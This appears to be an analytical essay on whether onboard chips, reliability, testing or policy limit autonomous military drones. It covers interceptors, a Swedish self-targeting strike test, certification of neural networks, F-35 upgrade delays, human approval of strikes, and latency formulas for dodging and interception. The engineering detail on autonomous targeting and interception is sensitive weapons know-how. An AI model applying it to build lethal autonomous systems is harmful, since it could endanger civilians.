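Small models are suited to shooting down drones for the same reason Phalanx was suited to shooting down missiles. The target is in the air, often against plain sky, with few civilian objects nearby. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software should be much better than a human at carrying out these interceptions, because Russian drones now manoeuvre to escape and a pilot has to cope with delayed video and gusts of wind he cannot feel.

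In October 2025 most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on a pilot watching live video. Azhnyuk said that these interceptors lacked the AI of Merops, an interceptor from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Azhnyuk's own anti-Shahed module finds the target, outlines it and tracks it, while the pilot chooses the direction of attack. Azhnyuk's company told Militarnyi that it would add autonomous guidance and an automatic decision to strike.

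European companies go further in their descriptions. Origin Robotics of Latvia began delivering its BLAZE interceptor to Latvia, Belgium and Estonia by February 2026, and BATTLESPACE Updates' *UNMANNED SYSTEMS UPDATE* (2026) calls it "fully autonomous". Nordic Air Defence's K100XR also uses AI to intercept aircraft. *This 1-pound drone killer is the size of a Subway sandwich* (Cawley, 2026) reports that it is about a foot long, weighs about a pound (450 grams) and can exceed 350 kilometres an hour. That weight includes its computer, whereas an AI-flown fighter can carry a much larger one. These descriptions show that manufacturers think a very small computer is enough for the job, but they don't show how often the interceptors hit their targets.

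Weather probably limits The Fourth Law's module more than its chip does. The module's stated detection range is 50 to 1,000 metres, depending on conditions. An interceptor closing on a Shahed from behind at 33 metres per second would have about 30 seconds to steer if it detected the drone at 1,000 metres, and about 1.5 seconds at 50 metres. Halving a 30-millisecond computing delay would save only 15 milliseconds in either case.

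### The Swedish test

In a Swedish test in January 2026, which the technology press publicised that September, a drone chose its own target, unlike the Ukrainian attack drones described above, for which a person chooses. It flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a report from the news site TechRadar. People started the mission and set its limits, and a standby pilot did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stressed that the drone also depended on a map that humans had drawn. Within that map, nobody told it which vehicle to attack, so this was self-targeting.

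Scaleout, which supplied the AI, had described the system's modest hardware months earlier in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The system ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, for which Nvidia has since announced a successor, and used the smallest YOLOv8 detector. That detector scores about 37 percent on COCO, slightly less than the small model whose accuracy Miller and Lohn considered a serious sacrifice. The delay stayed at around 30 milliseconds at −18 °C. This is several times longer than a detector of that size takes in a benchmark, but at 20 metres a second the drone moves only 60 centimetres in that time.

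The test is good evidence that a 25-watt module can run the whole sequence from detection to attack, but much weaker evidence of how often the sequence would succeed in a war. The system had three types of military vehicle to find, and Scaleout does not report the number of attempts. According to InternetUA, a data connection stayed open throughout the exercise, so the drone did not have to work under jamming, even if the software did not use the connection. The test was part of a winter demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors, whose press release did not mention the strike.

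### The work left to people and cameras

The main objection to this view is that current chips look sufficient partly because people still do the hardest part of the work. With VGI-9 or TFL-1, the pilot finds the truck and decides that it is military. At a demonstration in Florida, one soldier attacked three targets using Auterion software. The software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance, but the soldier assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, according to Defense and Munitions. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to four in five successful strikes on Russian refineries, according to CSIS. It flies parts of its route autonomously, but its final approach is mainly manual. One exception is a Russian drone with a Jetson Orin that picked its own target, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three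 Ukrainians* (2026).

This objection limits what the Ukrainian hit rates can prove, because they measure how well a drone reaches a target, not how well it chooses one. But it does not show that a faster chip would lead Ukraine to let drones choose targets. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon allow this for its long-range drones, because they spend too much time above Russian cities and civilians.

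Strike precision is also low. Ukrainian operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the weak spot that would destroy it. With VGI-9, a pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour if the link survives, but not under jamming, when guidance matters most. CSIS expects improvements in both AI and onboard hardware to reduce this margin of error, so better chips might help.

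Better chips would not solve the problem of bad weather, because no chip can restore detail that the camera did not capture. The Kyiv Independent reported that light rain at a training field in western Ukraine blurred the camera of a D4, a cheap attack drone that was using onboard AI to search for a car serving as a practice target. The drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and found the car. Fog also caused problems for the detector in the Swedish test.

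Better cameras cost more than the computers they are paired with. In The Fourth Law's $800 interceptor package, the module costs $300 and the thermal camera $500. A night version of the company's attack drone, also with a thermal camera, costs 48,000 hryvnias, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. That is more than two and a half times the price of Vyriy's daytime drone with the same module.

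## The view that reliability, testing and institutions are the limit

People who think that reliability, testing and institutions are the limit can accept that small chips are slow and still deny that faster ones would put autonomous weapons into service. If a drone could carry a data-centre GPU that weighed nothing and drew no power, rain would still blur its camera, and its developers would still lack pictures that show which people are civilians. Its army would still have to test it and train soldiers to use it, and commanders might still want a person to approve each attack.

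Steckler (2026) makes the most detailed case for this view in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, drew on his service and on interviews with soldiers, officials and people in the defence industry. He sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US military into eight groups, and onboard computing is one item in the first group.

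### Eight barriers and what a war would remove

The table gives one of Steckler's examples for each barrier and shows how he expects a total war against an equal opponent such as China to affect that barrier.

| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Drones cannot reliably tell a destroyed vehicle from a working one | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
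| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025 | Resistance gives way after the early stages |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Procedures speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
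| Industrial challenges | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but shortages of components last for years |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Testing speeds up, but a minimum standard remains |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off installing an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Still complex, however urgent the war |
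| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but approval probably stays |

Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit doesn't worry about equipment failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Yet Ukraine had not adopted full autonomy at scale, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Steckler attributes this to humans still outperforming the available systems. If he is right, institutions explain slow American adoption much better than they explain why Ukraine still needs so many pilots.

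Soldiers' complaints also point to reliability. One whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said that the fibre-optic cables Russia attached to its drones had worked far better than AI. The article, *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, drew on more than a dozen interviews and reported that no weapon yet did everything from navigation to the strike without a pilot, although each capability was available and increasingly common. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that neither side used the technology widely, but expected adoption to grow within 18 months.

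The 2023 CSIS paper *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* examines why Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks while much of the Pentagon struggled to do so despite having far more time and money. The Pentagon can buy any chip the volunteers can, so chips are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Details the camera did not record

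Kateryna Bondar blamed Ukraine's mostly analogue combat footage for models that can't tell soldiers from civilians. The problem starts in training, because someone has to label thousands of pictures correctly to teach a network this distinction. If a labeller can't tell who is a civilian, the label is a guess, and the network learns to reproduce it. Some units have made the problem worse by lowering the resolution of the video their drones transmit, which Steckler says they do to avoid detection.

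The same lack of detail limits the drone in flight. At 100 metres, an analogue camera with a 90-degree view captures a scene 200 metres across. If the picture is 720 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 28 centimetres. A standing adult is six pixels tall and two wide, and a coloured armband is smaller than one pixel. If a farmer with a hoe and a soldier with a rifle produce the same 12 pixels, a network of any size will give the same answer for both. If 30 of every 100 people who look like this are civilians, the most accurate program possible would call all 100 soldiers and be wrong about 30.

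The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general form of this point. Let X be who the person is, Y the image and Z the program's output, and let I measure how much one quantity reveals about another. If the program sees only the image, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so no computation can reveal more about who the person is than the image does. Software that sharpens pictures can add a convincing rifle, but that detail comes from its training pictures.

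More computing helps when a small model fails to use information in the images. A larger model could combine many frames or analyse how a person moves. A sharper camera would also help, but doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the number of pixels and roughly quadruples the computation a typical detector needs. Flying closer requires no extra computing, but at 20 metres the person is still only 30 pixels tall, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would reach them in one second.

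Some distinctions are not visible at any image resolution. A civilian may carry a rifle, and a soldier who is trying to surrender wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. Enemies also use disguises and decoys. US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable decoys and cloaks that mask body heat. A network learns from pictures of how the enemy looked in the past, so it may not recognize an enemy whose appearance has changed.

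A reliable autonomous system may need a great deal of data. Waymo's latest self-driving dataset has more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and no army has anything similar for the places where it may have to fight. Extra data can also do harm. In one case Steckler cites, autonomous vehicles trained on crashes learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more. The US military also makes poor use of the data it has. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology officer said that the Navy captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

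### Why learned flight software is hard to certify

Before an aircraft enters service, its makers must convince an authority that its software is safe. For ordinary software, engineers write requirements, such as giving a warning when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. They show which lines of code meet each requirement and run tests that exercise every branch of the program. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, uses this method, and military authorities want similar evidence.

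The method doesn't work for a neural network. Its code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can't identify which ones meet a given requirement. A test can therefore cover all the code and provide almost no evidence of what the network will do with the next image.

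Engineers can instead treat the network as a black box and count its failures. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, they need about 3/p trials in a row without a failure, or 3,000 trials for a rate of one in 1,000. Civil regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Strictly, engineers must restart the count when they retrain the network to recognise new camouflage, because retraining produces a different network. Ukraine's quick retraining is therefore a serious problem for this kind of testing, although it is an advantage in combat.

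Some small neural networks can be mathematically proven to behave as specified. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. The smallest YOLO26 object detector has 2.4 million parameters. Newer tools can handle larger networks, but a proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. A rule such as "turn right when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left" can be written in terms of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a truck. Faster chips don't provide that formula, and the larger networks they allow are even harder to analyse.

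A common workaround is to have a simple, conventional program supervise the learned one and take over if the aircraft flies too low or turns too hard. Human pilots can do the same, as they did aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by learned controllers. This may be enough for flying, because height and speed are easy to check. It is much less useful for choosing targets, because if a simple program could recognise civilians, the learned one would be unnecessary.

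Testing is expensive even without neural networks. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. According to a summary of Miller and Lohn's study from CSET, onboard AI needs extra testing because it will do worse in the field than in controlled demonstrations. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its operational testing office and 80 percent to its budget. Less testing might get weapons into service sooner, but Steckler expects soldiers to reject equipment that nobody has shown to work. The Army's experience with the Shadow drone gives his view some support. Crews found it slow to launch and awkward to control from a busy cockpit, and units began leaving it behind when they deployed.

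### The F-35's new computer

Military aircraft often fly with old processors long after faster ones go on sale. Their software may depend on the exact timing of the old chip, so engineers who replace the chip have to retest everything that relied on it. The cores in modern chips also share memory and can delay one another, which makes it hard to establish the longest time a task may take.

The F-35 fighter is the most expensive example. Its Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade includes a new core processor, more memory and a new cockpit display. A larger set of improvements, called Block 4, depends on TR-3. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late.

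The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because TR-3 was not ready. According to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025), it resumed a year later, partly to avoid leaving possibly more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, parked at the manufacturer. All 110 that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, and GAO named TR-3 as the main cause.

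The Pentagon's testing office found that none of the F-35s delivered with the new TR-3 computer through September 2025 were combat-capable, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports that the office called the software "predominately unusable" for most of that year, citing instability and newly discovered faults.

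GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. Shortages of spare parts were one long-standing problem, but Air Force officials blamed the 2025 fall partly on new jets with unfinished software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report: Only One in Four F-35s Fully Mission Capable*. The article said that TR-3 aircraft still could not fly in combat.

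None of this involved a neural network choosing targets, but it shows how long even conventional software can delay the use of a faster computer, and learned software is unlikely to be easier. The case is mixed evidence against the hardware view, though. GAO attributed a three-year delay in combat-capable jets to "hardware and software issues", in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: ‘Action Needed’ to Solve F-35 Block 4 Issues*, and the Pentagon wanted TR-3 because Block 4 needed more processing power than the older jets had. Until the upgrade is ready, pilots who go to war fly with the old processor, so a slow institution can limit a jet's hardware regardless of which chips are on sale.

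Testing and institutions have delayed military technology before. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that laser-guided bombs were technically viable in Vietnam, but lengthy testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine long delayed their wide use. Kreps contrasts AI with such cases, so it may not be delayed in the same way.

### Human control as a policy choice

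Ukraine's long-range strikes are probably the clearest case of a state having humans select targets for a reason other than computing limits, namely the danger to Russian civilians. These drones fly far beyond normal radio range, where autonomy should be most valuable, and they can carry larger computers than a 10-inch attack drone. A Kyiv Independent reporter predicted that Ukraine would not soon let them select their own targets, but this was not an announced policy. Ukraine also loses little by having humans choose, because a refinery doesn't move and planners can select it before launch.

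In the US military, getting approval to attack can take far longer than the computation needed to detect a target. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A detector that takes 30 milliseconds per image could process 10,000 images in five minutes. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Steckler notes that the word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

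Computing was plentiful in the 2026 US air campaign against Iran, and software speed does not seem to have been the constraint. An official told a journalist that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude to Maven, the military's targeting software, had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The processing and strike figures are not directly comparable, because analysts process some targets without intending to strike them. Steckler also points out that the faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

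How far policy is a separate limit depends on why a state wants a human involved. If it wants one because machines make too many mistakes, better AI could change the policy. A lower error rate would not answer an objection like that of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and wants them banned. Most governments seem to decide how much autonomy to allow for each task. The US Navy has let Phalanx fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades. Steckler accepts full autonomy for intercepting a missile aimed at a city but wants people to weigh the risk to civilians in other attacks.

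### What a larger computer would improve

One objection is that Steckler himself lists size, weight and power among the technical barriers. He writes that the best object detectors available on edge devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. His link appears to lead to a review, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, and the figure fits its benchmark tables. There, the smallest YOLO26 scores 39.8 percent, 30 percent lower than the 56.5 percent scored by the best detector, a version of D-FINE. Miller and Lohn's earlier study, from 2023, found a similar gap, with the smallest YOLOv7 scoring 32 percent below the largest.

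If that is where the number comes from, it reflects the difference between a small network and a large one, and is weak evidence of what an edge device can run. The large detector takes 12.8 milliseconds per image on a T4 GPU. If it slows down as much as the YOLO26 models do on a Jetson Orin Nano, it would take around 36 milliseconds there, or 28 images a second. The 30 percent loss is therefore realistic for a drone with a much cheaper chip, but too pessimistic for one that can carry a 25-watt module.

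More computing power would still reduce some reliability problems. Steckler notes that the best ways to navigate without GPS combine several kinds of sensor, and that each sensor adds weight and requires more power and computation. A drone could also run two different detectors and compare their results. If each missed 10 percent of targets and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 percent of targets would be missed by both. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a wet lens degrades the images for both detectors, and both were probably trained on the same footage.

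Waymo's cars carry bulky sensors and batteries large enough to power them, but they still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. Ample hardware is therefore not enough for full reliability, even on familiar streets. Steckler expects computing to stop being a problem soon for large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet that accompanies fighters, but thinks small expendable drones still need breakthroughs in models, batteries and chips. Judging by the Jetson timings, he seems too pessimistic about object detection on small drones. His view is more plausible for the models that would have to interpret a scene, which he says run far too slowly on a drone for battlefield decisions.

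## How much delay a control system can tolerate

Whether a computer is too slow depends on how soon the vehicle needs its output. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) analyses this for a robot moving through unfamiliar, cluttered surroundings. The robot has to arrive as early as possible, so it never brakes for an obstacle and can only dodge sideways. The longest delay it can tolerate depends on its speed, the range of its sensors and how hard it can accelerate.

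### The top speed for a dodge

A simplified version of the analysis takes a few lines. Suppose a drone flies at speed v and detects a tree at distance s. It will reach the tree in s/v seconds. For the first t seconds it flies straight on, because its camera and computer have not yet produced a command. Then it accelerates sideways at a. A body that starts from rest covers ½aτ² in τ seconds, so moving the distance d that clears the tree takes √(2d/a) seconds. The drone escapes if the delay and the sidestep together take no longer than s/v, which makes its top speed

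v = s / (t + √(2d/a)).

With a range of 10 metres and an acceleration of 20 m/s² (about twice gravity), a drone takes 224 milliseconds to sidestep half a metre. It can then fly at 8 metres a second with a latency of 1 second, 37 with 50 milliseconds, and 44 with 5 milliseconds. Cutting the latency from 1 second to 50 milliseconds makes the drone more than four times as fast, but a further cut to 5 milliseconds adds only 20 percent. Removing the latency entirely would add almost nothing more, because the sidestep would still take 224 milliseconds.

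Increasing the sensing range has no such ceiling, since doubling it doubles the top speed at any latency. A drone with a 50-millisecond delay that detects the tree at 12 metres can fly as fast as one with a 5-millisecond delay that detects it at 10. This gives the hardware view some support, because a faster chip can run a larger network, which detects small, distant objects better. Such a chip may be worth having even when lower latency would make little difference.

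Real quadcopters gain even less from fast computing than the formula suggests, because they have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) adds the tilt and the camera's delay to the calculation. In its example, a drone detects a thick pole 6 metres ahead. The camera takes up to 66 milliseconds to deliver an image, the tilt takes 125 milliseconds, and the sidestep takes about 240. The drone can avoid the pole at speeds up to 12.0 metres a second if its navigation program needs 65 milliseconds per image, and up to 13.5 if the program needs 10. Both programs were timed on a desktop processor. On the Jetson TX2 that the real drone carried, the faster program took 42 milliseconds, which by the same formula would allow 12.6 metres a second.

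In simulated flights at the pole, the programs differed far more than that. The slower one builds a map and needs two or three observations before it adds an obstacle. With realistic, noisy depth images, it failed completely at 5 metres a second, less than half its theoretical limit. The faster one, a neural network trained on similarly noisy images, made no mistakes up to 7 metres a second. Part of that advantage comes from lower latency, since waiting for a third image takes time, but a faster processor would not have reduced the noise in the slower program's images.

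Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, reached a similar conclusion by throwing balls at a two-kilogram quadcopter. The quadcopter detected the balls by radar and ran its software on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer, without a GPU or a neural network. It dodged the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres a second. Processing a radar frame took about 14 milliseconds. Indoors, the software typically needed another 61 milliseconds to decide that a dodge was necessary, and moving aside took about 330 milliseconds. Mandaokar and Rinner also calculated that, for a drone that detects obstacles only 2 metres away, reducing the camera's delay from 26 milliseconds to 7 would raise the top speed from 3.38 to 3.49 metres a second.

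The sensor's measurement rate mattered more. When Mandaokar and Rinner replayed 300 recorded throws using only every third radar frame, the software triggered later. It triggered early enough to guarantee a dodge on 183 throws, down from 283. Those counts assume the worst case, a ball heading for the exact centre of the drone. With the balls' actual paths, the number fell only from 298 to 288.

### When milliseconds do matter

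Delay reduces a drone's safe speed by a larger proportion when the obstacle is also moving. The formula allows a closing speed of 44 metres a second with a 5-millisecond delay, or 37 with a 50-millisecond delay. If another drone approaches head-on at 20 metres a second, the first drone can fly at only 24 or 17 metres a second. The faster computer then allows over 40 percent more speed, compared with about 20 percent when the obstacle is stationary. Camera-based systems can still cope with fast encounters. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes flight tests in which aircraft avoided one another using vision alone at closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the aircraft get 2 metres closer during a 50-millisecond delay.

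Agile vehicles also benefit more from fast computing, because they sidestep faster and the delay is a larger share of the total time. At 200 m/s², an acceleration more typical of a missile than a drone, the half-metre sidestep takes 71 milliseconds, and reducing the latency from 50 milliseconds to 5 raises the top speed by about 60 percent. Quadcopters accelerate far less. Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019) reported that a very low-latency camera would let a quadcopter fly about 12 percent faster if its motors could lift 20 times its weight. The most powerful quadcopters of the time could lift about ten times their weight.

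### Hitting a moving target

Delay can make an interceptor miss because it steers towards where the target was. If a target flies at 50 metres a second and the software steers towards its position in an image that is 50 milliseconds old, the interceptor aims 2.5 metres behind it. The software can remove most of this error by assuming that the target keeps its speed and direction. But if the target has initial speed v and acceleration a, it moves vt + ½at² during a delay t, while the software predicts vt, which leaves an error of ½at².

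For a target accelerating at 20 m/s², the error is 2.5 centimetres after a 50-millisecond delay and 10 metres after 1 second. It grows with the square of the delay, so a delay 20 times as long makes the error 400 times as large. At short delays, the error is too small to matter. Halving the 50-millisecond delay would reduce it by less than 2 centimetres, while a Shahed's wingspan is about 2.5 metres. An interceptor that has to pass within half a metre of its target can tolerate a delay of 224 milliseconds. This matches the time for the sidestep in the first example because the target's swerve is the same manoeuvre.

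These errors are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the software knows the target's velocity exactly. An error of 1 metre a second in its estimate adds 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which is twice the error from the target's acceleration. Averaging over more images improves the estimate but takes time. Software can also estimate the acceleration and follow a steady turn, but if the target then reverses its turn, the error is at², or 5 centimetres. Against a missile that can accelerate at 200 m/s², all the errors from acceleration are ten times as large, and a delay of 100 milliseconds leaves an error of 1 metre. Saving milliseconds is worthwhile against such a missile if the interceptor can turn sharply enough to use them.

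### Whether the sensor, computer or airframe sets the limit

These formulas treat the computer as a delay and ignore its weight. Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Roofline Model for UAVs*, included both in what they call the F-1 model, named after the racing cars. Their drone brakes for an obstacle instead of dodging it. If it flies at speed v and makes a decision every T seconds, it travels up to vT before it reacts, and then v²/2a while it brakes. It stops in time if these distances add up to no more than the sensor's range d. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

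v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T).

The decision rate, 1/T, is the rate of the slowest stage. If the camera takes 60 images a second, the computer processes 20 and the flight controller runs 1,000 times a second, the drone makes 20 decisions a second and the computer is the bottleneck.

A drone's safe speed rises steeply with its decision rate at first, then levels off. For a drone with a 10-metre sensing range that can brake at 50 m/s², one decision a second allows 9 metres a second, ten allow 27, and a hundred allow 31. No rate allows more than 32. Krishnan and colleagues call the point where the speed levels off the "knee". Below it, the drone can fly faster if it gets a faster sensor or computer, whichever is the slower of the two. Above it, only a change to the airframe, such as stronger motors or less weight, makes a difference.

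The computer also affects how fast a drone can safely fly, because the weight of the chip and its heat sink reduces the drone's acceleration. Krishnan and colleagues compared two computers for the DJI Spark, a small camera drone, both running DroNet, a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Intel's Neural Compute Stick weighs 47 grams, draws less than 1 watt and processes 150 images a second. Nvidia's AGX processes 230, but weighs 280 grams and needs a 162-gram heat sink to get rid of 30 watts. The Spark could safely fly faster with the slower computer. In their model, halving the AGX's power without slowing it down would shrink the heat sink to 81 grams and raise the safe speed by 75 percent.

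This is an extreme case, because the Spark weighs only about 300 grams, less than the AGX and its heat sink together. But the weight of a backup computer, which Tesla includes in its cars for reliability, also slows a larger drone. On the AscTec Pelican, a research quadcopter, adding a second Jetson TX2 reduced the safe speed by a third.

Whether the hardware limited the Pelican also depended on which program the drone ran. With one TX2, its knee is at 43 decisions a second. A conventional program that builds a map and plans a path through it managed 1.1 decisions a second, which limited the drone to 2.3 metres a second. It would have to run 39 times as fast to reach the knee. DroNet and a similar network managed 178 and 55 decisions a second on the same chip, so a faster chip would not have helped them.

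Krishnan and colleagues tested the model on four quadcopters they had built, flying each towards an obstacle 3 metres away at different speeds. The model's predicted safe speeds were 5.1 to 9.5 percent too high. According to the model, 50 grams of extra weight reduced one drone's safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 metres a second. But that drone already weighed 1.62 kilograms and its motors could lift only about 1.74 kilograms, so a drone with more thrust to spare would lose much less speed.

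The F-1 model uses the time between decisions as the delay, which is too short when the stages overlap. For the truck-following drone described earlier, T would be 33 milliseconds, although the full loop takes 90. This error could matter more on a faster drone. The model is therefore most useful for finding the bottleneck and less reliable for setting a speed limit.

### Event cameras and neuromorphic chips

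An ordinary camera adds delay because it takes pictures at fixed intervals. If an obstacle appears just after one exposure, the camera doesn't record it until the next, which can be 33 milliseconds later at 30 images a second. In an event camera, each pixel sends its own signal within microseconds when its brightness changes, and otherwise sends nothing. This nearly eliminates the delay between exposures and also reduces motion blur.

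The time saved is small compared with the rest of the loop. Mandaokar and Rinner compared their radar with an earlier drone that dodged balls using an event camera. That drone processed each 10-millisecond batch of events in 3.5 milliseconds on a Jetson TX2, about 10 milliseconds faster than the radar system processed a frame. At their highest closing speed, the gap shrinks by 15 centimetres in that time. The event camera triggered a dodge at about 3 metres, whereas the radar did so at 8 to 9.5 metres on average when the drone hovered outdoors.

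Event cameras may be more useful for flying in poor light. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a network trained in simulation that steered a real quadcopter around obstacles at 5.8 lux, about the level of a dimly lit street. That could help a drone fly at night even if it reacted no faster. Powering the computer is still a problem for the smallest drones. According to *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), most event-camera navigation systems run their networks on a computer on the ground or on an onboard computer that draws at least 10 watts, about ten times what a palm-sized drone can spare.

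Neuromorphic chips could reduce that power. They run spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and do little work when nothing changes. The best-known is Intel's Loihi, and *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (2026) describes real flights by a small drone with a spiking navigation network adapted to it. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that PilotNet, a small network that steers a car from camera images, took 2.5 milliseconds and 1.31 millijoules per image on the second-generation chip. Intel had earlier reported 65.4 milliseconds for the same network at almost the same energy. The paper attributes the difference to moving data in and out of the chip and other system delays. Data transfer still took more than half the time in the paper's faster version.

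More complicated networks are slower. *The More the Merrier* (2026) reports a robot-control system of about 30,000 neurons that occupied two or three Loihi 2 chips. It drew 0.88 watts in total, but each output took 88 milliseconds and 78 millijoules. In the fruit-detection study, a standard object detector on an Orin Nano used about the same energy per image but finished in about 6 milliseconds. The two systems did different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the energy saving from neuromorphic chips comes from their lower power draw when idle. The Orin Nano drew 6 watts when idle.

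That saving can be very large for a sensor that spends most of its time waiting. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) describes a neuromorphic drone detector that uses about 10 milliwatts, including its event camera, while a conventional network on a GPU used 2.64 watts. The conventional network was somewhat more accurate, and the neuromorphic one performed poorly on high-flying drones that covered only a few pixels.

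Spiking networks do not always need a special chip. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on tiny drones, cites one that ran on an ordinary microcontroller and stabilised a palm-sized Crazyflie drone with 500 control updates a second. But the review calls neuromorphic control "an emerging technology rather than a standard tool". If a military drone already carries a Jetson, that computer is fast enough for most dodges, so the main benefit of a neuromorphic chip would probably be longer flights and less weight.

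### Human reaction time and radio delay

Human pilots are much slower than any of these systems. A person takes about 200 to 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal, and longer when there are several possible responses. A remote pilot also has to wait for the video to arrive and for the command to travel back. On a small drone, the camera, the video equipment and the control link typically add 30 to 100 milliseconds, and a link through a geostationary satellite adds half a second.

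The table applies the two formulas to these delays, with the same 10-metre sensing range, half-metre sidestep and accelerations of 20 m/s² as before. The delays are round numbers and leave out the time motors or control surfaces take to respond.

| Who or what steers | Delay | Top speed for a dodge | Error in predicting a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | 50 ms | 37 m/s | 2.5 cm |
| Pilot on board | 250 ms | 21 m/s | 0.6 m |
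| Remote pilot, direct radio link | 300 ms | 19 m/s | 0.9 m |
| Remote pilot, geostationary satellite | 800 ms | 10 m/s | 6.4 m |

The table somewhat understates human ability, because a skilled pilot can anticipate events. Reaction time matters much less on a racing course that the pilot knows by heart than when an obstacle appears without warning.

Still, a computer needs to process only five images a second, or one every 200 milliseconds, to react about as fast as a person. Even by the slowest published timings, the Orin Nano can run the largest YOLO26 detector at roughly that rate, though the Orlan-10's old graphics processor is far too slow.

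A control system can tolerate much more delay in choosing a target than in steering towards it. A drone that spots a parked truck from a kilometre away and flies towards it at 20 metres a second will arrive in 50 seconds. If its software takes 5 seconds to decide whether to attack, the drone still has 900 metres in which to steer, so even a general-purpose model that needs several seconds to answer could be fast enough for that decision.

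## Experiments with learned controllers on racing drones and fighter aircraft

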